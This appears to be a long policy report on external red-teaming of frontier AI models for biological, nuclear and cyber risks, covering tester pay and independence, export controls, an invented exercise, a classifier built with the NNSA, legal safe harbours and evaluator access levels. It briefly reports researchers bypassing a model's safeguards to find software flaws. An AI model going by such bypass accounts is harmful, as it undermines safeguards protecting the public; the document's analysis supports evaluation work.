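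A better agreement would distinguish between the hazardous material and the tester's judgement, and name someone outside the product team, or outside the company, whom the tester could go to with a serious concern. Some evaluators can already speak for themselves. SecureBio, for example, published its own report on GPT-6.2. An individual expert on a short contract may have less power than an established non-profit to insist on such terms.

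### Pay

Ahmad and colleagues list fair compensation among the steps needed to protect testers. Pay also affects who takes part, because experienced virologists and weapons specialists usually have other work. If the pay is poor, those who accept are more likely to have another reason for wanting access to the model.

A bounty pays only for success, which suits a search for holes in safeguards because one working attack proves that a hole exists. In capability tests, finding that a model can't help is just as useful as finding that it can, so it makes more sense to pay testers by the hour or day, whatever they find.

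Amazon's accounts of its CBRN tests name the contractors but not their fees. Without some idea of the fees, an outsider can't judge how much a contractor would lose by displeasing its client. A contractor could state whether one developer provides more than, say, a quarter of its income, without disclosing the exact fee.

### Conflicts of interest

Ahmad and colleagues argue that external red-teaming makes results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. Outside testers have no product to launch, which removes the most obvious conflict. But the developer still chooses them, pays them and decides whether to hire them again.

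The Nova Premier exercise shows both the value and the limits of a hired evaluator. Nemesys reported that the model answered 78 of 120 biology prompts directly, including 44 that experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary, though not sufficient, to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. Elsewhere in the same document, Amazon writes that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release.

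The two statements are compatible, because the threshold required more than the ability Nemesys found, but someone who read only the summary would get a much more reassuring impression. Amazon also describes Nemesys as an independent auditor that reviewed its CBRN results, although Nemesys had chosen the 120 prompts and run that part of the testing itself. A second organisation would have been more likely to notice a poor choice of prompts.

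Another difficulty is that only a few organisations do this work, and they serve several developers. Deloitte tested Amazon's first Nova models for biological risks and graded Anthropic's trial. METR reviewed Amazon's tests of automated AI research and also tested Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon said it chose its first CBRN partners partly because they had worked, or were working, with other developers. Nemesys began with radiological and nuclear work for Amazon, added biology for Nova Premier, and covered all four CBRN domains by Nova 2.0 Lite.

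An evaluator that has tested several companies' models can recognise an unusual result, and new clients don't have to pay for it to learn the job. But if it wrongly believes that a certain step would stop most attackers, it may give several developers the same false reassurance, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Developers could guard against this by having another firm repeat part of each exercise, or by changing firms every few releases. Both cost money, and changing firms only works if there are enough qualified ones to choose from.

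People also move between developers and the bodies that test them. Former OpenAI and Google employees work at the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Star. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang co-wrote a study of whether language models help novices with biology tasks while he was at Scale AI, and joined OpenAI in June 2026. Such moves are a good reason to ask testers to declare past employers and to keep them off exercises involving a company they have recently left or hope to join. They are not evidence of bias, and the institute would probably struggle to find model specialists who had never worked for a developer.

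Access to an unreleased model can create a conflict of interest. Ahmad and colleagues note that testers often have their own research or business interests, and that early access could give them an unfair advantage. They say the issue needs addressing but don't propose a specific remedy. A developer could forbid testers to use the access for their own work until release, or invite testers from competing institutions. A ban would be fairest to everyone else, but early access is probably part of the reason some academics take part.

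It also matters how the company handles the testers' report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored seven of twelve developers at zero on involving internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Most of these companies' published frameworks therefore give little assurance that anyone independent of the product team will see an inconvenient finding. Under the voluntary White House accord, such findings would go to independent board committees. Some developers have also agreed to host evaluators inside their laboratories, which gives them a closer view but makes their independence harder to protect.

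### Harm to testers

Red-teamers have to think like adversaries and handle harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can make them less productive or harm them psychologically, and are particularly concerned about people from marginalised groups. They recommend mental health support, informed consent and fair pay, but give no figures on how many of OpenAI's testers have used such support or whether it helped.

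Much of the material in a weapons exercise is dry and technical, so the strain may be less obvious than for people who review violent images. The strain may come from spending days working out how to kill large numbers of people, or from learning something alarming and being unable to talk about it. An ordinary confidentiality agreement can make this worse by preventing a tester from explaining the problem to a therapist. The developer can avoid that by arranging a counsellor whom the agreement covers.

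Testers can only give meaningful consent if they know the subject before they start and can stop without losing pay. Organisers can also limit how much each person has to read. Ahmad and colleagues expect automated red-teaming to reduce the time people spend on unpleasant outputs and free them for the areas where human judgement adds most. In a weapons exercise, though, the answers that most need human judgement are likely to be the most worrying ones, so automation may reduce the experts' hours of exposure but still leave them to read the worst outputs.

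### Who can still judge the answers

As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge them. Ahmad and colleagues foresaw this in 2024, and later results support them. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models solve difficult problems in laboratory procedures. Expert virologists average 22.1 per cent on it, even with internet access. Amazon's Nova 1.0 Pro scored 15 per cent, and its Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 per cent. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

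Someone who scores low on the test can still be a good grader, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, especially with an agreed answer key. Grading is harder in an open-ended exercise when the model proposes something that isn't in any key. A virologist outside the relevant speciality may be unable to tell whether the proposal is brilliant or useless, and the few people who could tell may be busy, working for a competitor or unwilling to take part.

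Developers can stretch the supply of experts in several ways. They can give each part of an answer to a different specialist, or have several people score it and check how far they disagree. They can also ask the model questions that experiments have already settled, as OpenAI did with academics' unpublished results, so that nobody has to judge whether the answer sounds right. This works well for predictions but less well for plans, which nobody can safely test.

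Developers also use language models as graders, as Amazon does for one of its benchmarks on laboratory procedures. This is cheap and lets them score hundreds of answers, but the grading model may share the tested model's mistakes and mark them as correct. Experts can check a sample of the grades, but the check is reliable only on questions they understand, so the method saves expert time without removing the need for experts.

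### New public money in Britain

Governments can fund more testers whose income does not depend on developers. In October 2026 the UK announced a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute (Eastern Eye, *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*). Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls the institute the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating cutting-edge models.

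In the same announcement, the government committed £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab is part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, and the remaining £65 million will pay for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reproduce the government's text, gives the fullest account of the lab. The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, and will work with the UK's health security, animal health and defence science agencies.

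OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits. Both will also give the lab access to their models. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI for the life sciences, will provide models and expertise.

According to the government's text, the lab will first work to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The text does not give it a duty to test AI models before release, which remains the work of the AI Security Institute. Hindustan Times describes one of the lab's two objectives more ambitiously, as ensuring that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

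The lab could still affect red-teaming. Over time it may train more people who understand both biology and language models, but in the short term it will compete with developers, contractors and the institute for the same small group of specialists. If ministers later asked it to evaluate models, its funding would also be a problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to two-thirds of the £300 million announced for it, in credits and services rather than cash.

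### Dividing the invented exercise's 480 hours

The developer in the invented exercise has twelve experts for 40 hours each and assigns them as follows.

| Role | People | Hours | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 5 | 200 | Write the tasks and carry out the attempts |
| Specialists in past weapons programmes | 2 | 80 | Check that the tasks reflect problems real groups have faced, and advise on whether the help would be usable |
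| Model specialists | 2 | 80 | Help the biologists get the best from the helpful-only model and test the release candidate's safeguards |
| Graders | 3 | 120 | Score the attempts without knowing who made them or with which tools |

Before signing contracts, the developer asks all twelve about their other clients and recent employers. One of the graders also works for a competitor. The developer keeps her because she will see only anonymised attempts and will not use the unreleased model until the grading is over. It records the connection in the exercise file. The developer pays everyone the same daily rate, whatever they find, and gives them access to a counsellor who has signed the confidentiality agreement.

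In the first week, the biologists write the tasks while the graders practise on sample answers until their scores are reasonably close. Over the next three weeks, each biologist makes two four-hour attempts a week, for a total of 30. Ten use only a search engine and published papers, ten use the helpful-only model as well, and ten use the release candidate. The organisers draw lots to decide which tools go with which attempt. All three graders score every attempt and have 48 minutes for each. In the fifth week, all twelve experts explore the model freely.

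The plan counts the helpful-only model's help as substantial if it is correct and usable for most steps in at least five of the ten attempts. If the graders count four, five and seven such attempts, one total is below the threshold and two meet it. The developer must then treat the result as a disagreement, assume that the model gives substantial help and add the extra safeguards.

Suppose the developer cuts the graders to save 120 hours and asks the biologists to score their own attempts. The biologists know which tools they used and what they hoped to find. They may give the model credit for a step they filled in themselves, or dismiss help that seems trivial to them but would matter a lot to someone with only a degree. If they count four successful attempts, the developer will release the model on schedule with standard safeguards. The rule about disagreement will never apply, because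 each attempt has only one score.

Keeping one grader would save 80 hours and preserve the blind scoring, but the developer still couldn't measure how much graders disagree. It could instead spend the 120 hours on three more biologists, who could make another 18 attempts. That would reduce the effect of chance on the result, but if the biologists were judging their own work too generously or too harshly, the extra attempts would have the same bias.

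## Export controls, classified information and legal risk for testers

The developer in the invented exercise has checked its twelve experts' skills, clients and recent employers. It also has to check their nationalities, because US export rules can apply to a test conducted entirely inside the United States. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) trace the problem to the deemed-export rule in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*. Under that rule, an American in Manhattan who shows a Canadian colleague a prompt containing controlled biological information has exported that information to Canada. Mistakes can bring civil and criminal penalties.

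Many of the leading biosecurity experts are foreign, so this affects a large part of an already small pool of testers.

### Two sets of export rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The EAR control proprietary information about how to produce certain pathogens and toxins, and call this information "technology".

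The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. Information controlled under ITAR is called "technical data".

Both definitions depend on what the information is for, regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that a model's answer can fall under the rules just as an engineer's drawing can. The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested this with an expert who used to classify items for the State Department. They asked plain questions of public models from four leading American developers, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical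 data in at least one category of military equipment. Nobody built anything to check the answers, so the test is better evidence that model outputs can fall under export controls than that they are dangerous.

### Why confidential results are controlled

Much of what a biologist knows falls outside both the EAR and the ITAR. The EAR exclude "published" information and "fundamental research". According to Stanford University's guidance, ITAR technical data does not include general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, or the results of fundamental research.

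Although models learn largely from public text, Just Security gives several reasons why these exclusions may not cover all their output. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. The ITAR also count information as public only if it reached people through certain channels, such as bookshops and libraries, so a fact from a website may be free to share under the EAR but not under the ITAR. And a model's answer to one person is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

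Red-team results are even less likely to qualify. Both exclusions require information to be generally available to the public, and as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, confidential test results are not. Developers keep red-team results confidential to avoid helping attackers. Publishing them might take some of them outside the EAR's scope, but it would also make them available to the people the rules are meant to stop.

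### Ways to comply

The simplest way to comply with the EAR is to work with people who need no licence. Developers can share certain biological technology without a licence if the recipients are nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. An exception called GOV also covers some foreign government bodies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence or counterproliferation. It might help a developer work with the UK AISI, but it would not cover an academic the developer had hired.

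For most other people, the developer needs a BIS licence, which can take a month or more. The ITAR are stricter. Their exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia do not cover information about biological agents, so sharing it with any foreign national almost always requires DDTC authorisation, which can also take a month or more. Both agencies can authorise repeated sharing with named people for several years, which would most benefit a company that tests a new model every few months.

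A developer can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for an advisory opinion on whether a transaction needs a licence and whether the bureau would be likely to grant one, but the opinion does not commit it to granting one. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) also gives written interpretations of its rules, which legal commentary on Mondaq compares to customs rulings.

Developers must also consider their own foreign employees, who may use unreleased models with few safeguards. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities, national laboratories and defence companies already use. For an AI company, such a plan would include logging what people ask internal models, screening staff, restricting access and conducting regular audits. The plan makes an accidental export less likely but does not remove any licence requirement.

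The EAR also forbid US persons, wherever they are, to provide services they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A US tester who gets a model to describe steps towards such a weapon might worry about breaking this rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith safety test should not count as such a service, but they want BIS to confirm this.

### Four foreign experts in the invented exercise

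Four of the twelve experts in the invented exercise are foreign nationals: a Canadian biologist, a British model specialist, a German grader and a South African biologist. None is a US permanent resident, whom the rules would treat like a citizen. Of their four countries, only South Africa is outside the Australia Group.

| Material | The eight Americans | The Canadian, Briton and German | The South African |
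|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers and search results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpublished answers and grades containing EAR technology | Yes | Yes, if the Australia Group provision covers that technology | Only with a BIS licence |
| Anything containing ITAR technical data | Yes | Only with DDTC authorisation | Only with DDTC authorisation |

Nobody knows which row an answer belongs in until someone has read it. Classifying an answer properly can take an expert hours, and by then a foreign tester will already have seen it. The developer therefore treats every unpublished answer as EAR technology from the start. It writes tasks that avoid military modification, and tells testers to stop and call its export lawyer if an answer turns to that subject. The two specialists in past weapons programmes, both American, discuss military programmes only with the other Americans.

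The developer applies for the South African biologist's licence on the first day of the six weeks. If the licence takes a month, it will arrive in the fifth week, after the three weeks of scored attempts have ended. While she waits, she could legally make attempts with only a search engine and published papers. But she would then make six of the ten search-only attempts, and an apparent difference between the tools might be a difference between her and the other biologists.

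The developer leaves her out of the comparison. She helps write the tasks from published sources in the first week. The other four biologists make 24 attempts, eight with each set of tools, so the threshold for substantial help becomes four attempts out of eight.

The loss would be greater if the tasks involved ITAR technical data. Without authorisation, all four foreign experts would have to leave that part of the exercise. The team would then have three biologists, one model specialist and two graders, and the biologists would make 18 attempts, six with each set of tools.

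Suppose the helpful-only model's true rate of giving substantial help is 40 per cent, below the developer's threshold of half. If the attempts are independent, the measured rate would still reach the threshold by chance 37 per cent of the time with ten attempts and 46 per cent with six. The smaller test would therefore be more likely to make the developer add safeguards that its own rule did not call for. With only two graders, the developer would also learn less about how much expert judgements differ.

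The last week of testing needs separate limits because the experts explore the model freely, without set tasks that would keep them away from military subjects. The developer asks the foreign experts to use the release candidate that week, since its safeguards should block most answers on those subjects. The developer could have avoided some of these compromises by applying for the licence earlier, but only if it had already known whom it wanted to hire.

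### Whether the rules discourage testing

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that licensing delays could cause rules against the spread of biological weapons to increase the danger they are meant to reduce. Competition pushes developers to finish their evaluations in weeks. A developer that needs a licence can test only with Americans and lose expertise, postpone its release while rivals go ahead, or risk breaking the law. A single evaluation may require several authorisations from two agencies, and fixing the safeguards afterwards may require sharing more controlled information.

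OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the White House science and technology office on 27 October 2025 to ask for general authorisations from BIS and DDTC covering exports and deemed exports for safety work on CBRN and other sensitive subjects (Lehane, 2025). Alternatively, he asked the agencies to confirm that such work needs no authorisation. Either answer would let companies use vetted staff without a long licensing process.

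The timing problem is real for anyone who needs a licence, but neither Lehane's letter nor the article by Bloomfield and colleagues includes an example of a test that the rules delayed, reduced or stopped, so it is hard to tell how many evaluations the rules have hindered. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in faster approval.

The same rules may also encourage testing, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. If a public model gives controlled information to foreign users, the developer may be responsible for the export. Civil liability is strict, according to Just Security, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model. Developers therefore have a good reason to find out what a model can produce before releasing it.

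The strength of this incentive depends on whether companies expect the agencies to enforce the rules against model answers. It could also discourage testing, because a company that tests its model creates a record that it knew about any problems it finds, and a cautious lawyer might advise against testing thoroughly. Protection for honest testing would reduce that worry, and developers would still be responsible for what they release.

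Bloomfield and colleagues propose protection of this kind, with both agencies issuing guidance, promising faster decisions and creating narrow exceptions for approved organisations. To qualify, an organisation might have to use experts from low-risk countries, screen its staff, keep records for the government to inspect and undergo audits. OpenAI's request would be simpler for companies, but its only stated condition is that staff be vetted. The narrower proposal from Bloomfield and colleagues seems better suited to information this dangerous, provided approval does not take months.

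### The June 2026 restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted access to two whole Anthropic models, going beyond controls on particular answers. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Mythos 5 only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

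The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationalities in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter followed a red-team finding by Amazon researchers who, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the finding revealed a weakness in the safeguards but no unusual capability. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government never published its own case. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the order appeared in the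 Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on an EAR provision about the risk that exports will reach foreign military intelligence. It treated a model as an item under these rules and giving someone access to it as an export, and Mondaq describes both claims as novel.

On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests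 more often.

This kind of order is harder to plan for than an ordinary licence requirement. If one arrived in the third week of the invented exercise, all four foreign experts would lose access at once, including the three whom the Australia Group provision covers. An exemption two weeks later would come after the scored attempts had finished. Early cooperation may not prevent such an order, since Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model before release. Companies may also become more reluctant to share red-team findings if they think a single report could shut down a product.

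Commerce settled the matter only for those two models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that Commerce could take similar action against any future model. A presidential memorandum from the week before the letter listed help with personnel vetting among the ways national security agencies might work with AI companies. Vetting could help a developer decide whom to trust, but it does not replace a licence.

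Later rules have concentrated on hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts foreign access to advanced chips and the data centres that use them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also removes a control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Removing that control does little for red-teamers, whose main problem is the information in the model's answers. By early December 2026, neither Commerce nor State appeared to have published the guidance on safety testing that Bloomfield and colleagues had requested a year earlier.

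### Nuclear tests behind closed doors

Testing models for nuclear risks is harder still, because the people best able to judge a model's answers often cannot tell the developer what they know. An export authorisation would not solve this, because ITAR also requires anyone who transfers classified technical data to follow the US government's security manual for industry (eCFR).

Anthropic leaves this testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The two began working together in April 2024, and NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year. They then listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic.

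Anthropic turned the list into a classifier for conversations with Claude. The NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic did not want to reveal its users' conversations, so the company tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some benign, which it generated from the agency's examples. It sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

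In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

The classifier made no errors on benign prompts, but this result is weaker than it sounds because there were probably few of them. Anthropic does not report how many, but the error rates allow a rough estimate. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts, and its overall error rate was 3.8 per cent. Since all its errors were on harmful prompts, these made up about 0.038/0.052, or 73 per cent, of the set, and the other 27 per cent were benign. If "hundreds" means 300 prompts in total, roughly 80 were benign.

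A classifier that wrongly flags one benign prompt in a hundred would still have a 45 per cent chance of flagging none in a test of 80, since 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45. If a test of 80 benign prompts produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, found by solving (1 − *p*)⁸⁰ = 0.05. With 160 benign prompts and no false alarms, the limit would be about 1.9 per cent.

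Even a false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent matters, because harmful conversations are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, the classifier would flag about 370 harmless conversations along with nine or ten harmful ones.

The calculation also assumes that the artificial prompts resemble real conversations, but Anthropic found that real traffic was more complex. When the company ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that discussed nuclear weapons only in connection with events in the Middle East. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic red-teamers who did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier worked well in practice, but gave no false-alarm rate for real traffic.

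The arrangement lets a company build protections without seeing the classified information behind them. But Anthropic cannot fully check whether the NNSA's list covers the most important dangers, and outsiders can check even less. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, but a developer repeating the whole process would still need the agency's time.

### Testers without a contract

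Hired testers have the developer's permission to look for dangerous answers, but independent researchers who test a released model often do not. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading developers' terms of service prohibited tests of many of the most sensitive flaws. They knew of researchers who had lost access to accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. The paper omits most of the details to protect the people involved, so it is hard to judge how common this was.

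Researchers may also fear a lawsuit. In the United States, a developer could try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that bars getting around technical protections. Longpre and colleagues point out that when the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

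"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" asks developers for two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. The company would treat the research as authorised access and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The researcher would have to stay within the agreed scope, respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days.

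A promise not to sue would be of limited use if the company could still close the researcher's account. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would therefore make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any suspended by mistake. Because a malicious user could claim to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A company unwilling to give up control over approvals could instead offer a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review.

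Neither commitment would protect a researcher from criminal prosecution. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but the proposed safe harbour would cover much more than security. OpenAI also sees a gap here, and in his October 2025 letter Lehane asked for immunity for companies that red-team models for child-safety risks under strict conditions. A developer also cannot waive the government's export rules, so an independent tester in Boston who shows a foreign colleague export-controlled information from a model's answer could still be breaking them.

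In March 2024, OpenAI came closest to offering the proposed legal protection. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, and each reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this discretion the most important thing to change, because researchers cannot rely on protection that a company can withdraw when it dislikes their findings.

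Some developers have since invited outsiders to look for specific weaknesses, as OpenAI does with its biology bounty. In mid-2026, Anthropic launched a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible ways past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The announcement does not mention protection from lawsuits or account suspensions, so researchers should check the programme's terms before they start testing.

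## What testers are given: model versions, information and time

An independent researcher without a contract can usually test only the public product. Hired testers may also get unreleased versions of the model, information about how the company built it, and several weeks to work. The developer decides how much of each to give them, and if it chooses poorly, even a very good team can miss a danger.

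### Choosing the version

Ahmad and colleagues compare access to models without safeguards, models with some or all of their safeguards, and the deployed product. Models without safeguards include early snapshots, which the developer saves partway through training, and helpful-only models, which can have nearly all of their later training except the part that teaches them to refuse.

| Version | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
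|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | First signs of a new ability, in time to change later training | The finished model's full ability |
| Helpful-only model | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Whether the safeguards work |
| Partly safeguarded model | Whether refusal training works, and which abilities later training has added | The effect of safeguards still to come, such as classifiers |
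| Release candidate | Whether refusals and classifiers work together | The effect of account bans and other enforcement on the live service |
| Deployed product | How the whole system behaves, including enforcement and connected tools | Abilities behind the safeguards, and any problem until users already have access |

Testing a model early gives the developer time to act on the results, but later training may make them obsolete. Testers can examine the exact version available to the public if they wait until deployment, but people will already be using it when they find any problems.

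Testers in a weapons exercise need at least the helpful-only model, to measure capability, and the release candidate, to test the safeguards. Developers do not always train a helpful-only model by default, so supplying one may take extra work, and it is dangerous to keep because it refuses nothing.

The interface also affects what testers can do. OpenAI has given testers access through the ordinary product, a platform that shows several answers side by side, and an API, which lets testers' own programs send requests. Model specialists cannot easily run automated attacks through a chat window alone. If an API is the only access offered, a virologist may spend much of the first day learning to use it.

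### Access, information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it, and the time testers have. They divide model access into three depths:

- With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer.
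- Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose.
- With white-box access, testers can read and change the model's internal state and examine its safety classifiers separately.

Seeing a model's word probabilities helps testers find rare behaviour, which is slow to find by sampling. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who can only read answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the tester can also see the probability of each successive word, they can multiply these to calculate the answer's probability directly. This works best for short answers, such as multiple-choice answers. A laboratory plan can be worded in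 many ways, so the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to whether the model can write a good plan.

Fine-tuning brings out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the most a model can do. White-box methods can uncover still more, though Charnock and colleagues base this mainly on research with models whose weights are public.

Testers may need information about the model's training data, deployment settings and safeguards, and about the company's own test results. A tester who has read the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can better judge whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because its instructions forbade an answer. Transcripts of the company's own tests can show whether a low score came from a weak model or from testing that failed to bring out the model's abilities. Some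 evaluators get much less information. In one case, OpenAI gave METR only an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer short of time could partly compensate by giving testers richer information or deeper access, but they warn that rushed testers may be unable to use them. That probably depends on the information, since a specialist can read a list of known weaknesses in minutes but might need weeks to study a detailed account of the training data.

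### Three access levels and the European standard

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not spell out what that means for each test. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Under the Code, appropriate practice may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match three access levels to these standards.

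| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including snapshots, helpful-only versions and chains of thought, with classifiers on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning, word probabilities and classifier responses | AL2 plus full access to internal states and classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, broad outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | AL1 plus technical settings and detailed test methods | AL2 plus full test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
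| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |
| Proposed match in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Even AL1 is fairly demanding, because it includes model versions with few safeguards. The Code explicitly requires access to these versions for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should also have them before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. That seems sensible, but a developer could dispute it, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. They also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

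The levels are less clear about time. Charnock and colleagues describe testers at AL1 as having too little time to design their own tests, yet they give AL1 the same 20-day minimum as AL2 and elsewhere treat 20 days as long enough to design tests. A developer could use the levels to describe what testers may see, but it should report the number of days separately.

Under the uses Charnock and colleagues suggest, many weapons exercises would also fall under AL3, because the results are supposed to inform a release decision. In January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tested a closed model with white-box access. They considered AL2 clearly within companies' reach.

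### The security case against deeper access

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving testers more access. Testers who can see word probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's design, such as its size. Those who fine-tune the model or study its classifiers may learn which attacks work, and a leak of their findings would help real attackers. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one might unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to a rival. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, often just before a release.

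Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that held several developers' secrets would be an even more attractive target.

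Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with safeguards that other industries already use. Testers can work through an API or at the company's offices, so the model's weights never leave the developer's servers. The developer can give them temporary accounts, limit each person to the material they need and log what they open. Confidentiality agreements add legal protection, and a liaison can reduce the burden on other staff.

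These measures protect files better than know-how, because evaluators who move to another company still remember how a model works. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from embedded METR staff partly for this reason. Even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

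### How much time evaluators have had

The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Later evaluators have had longer.

| Subject | Evaluator | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and the UK institute | Less than a week | Before release |
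| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | Five tasks, mainly on AI research |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 5 weekdays to preliminary findings, 15 to the final report | An early variant with classifiers off, then an updated variant |
| AI research at Anthropic (August to October 2026) | METR | 11 weeks | Internal data, interviews and a private risk report |

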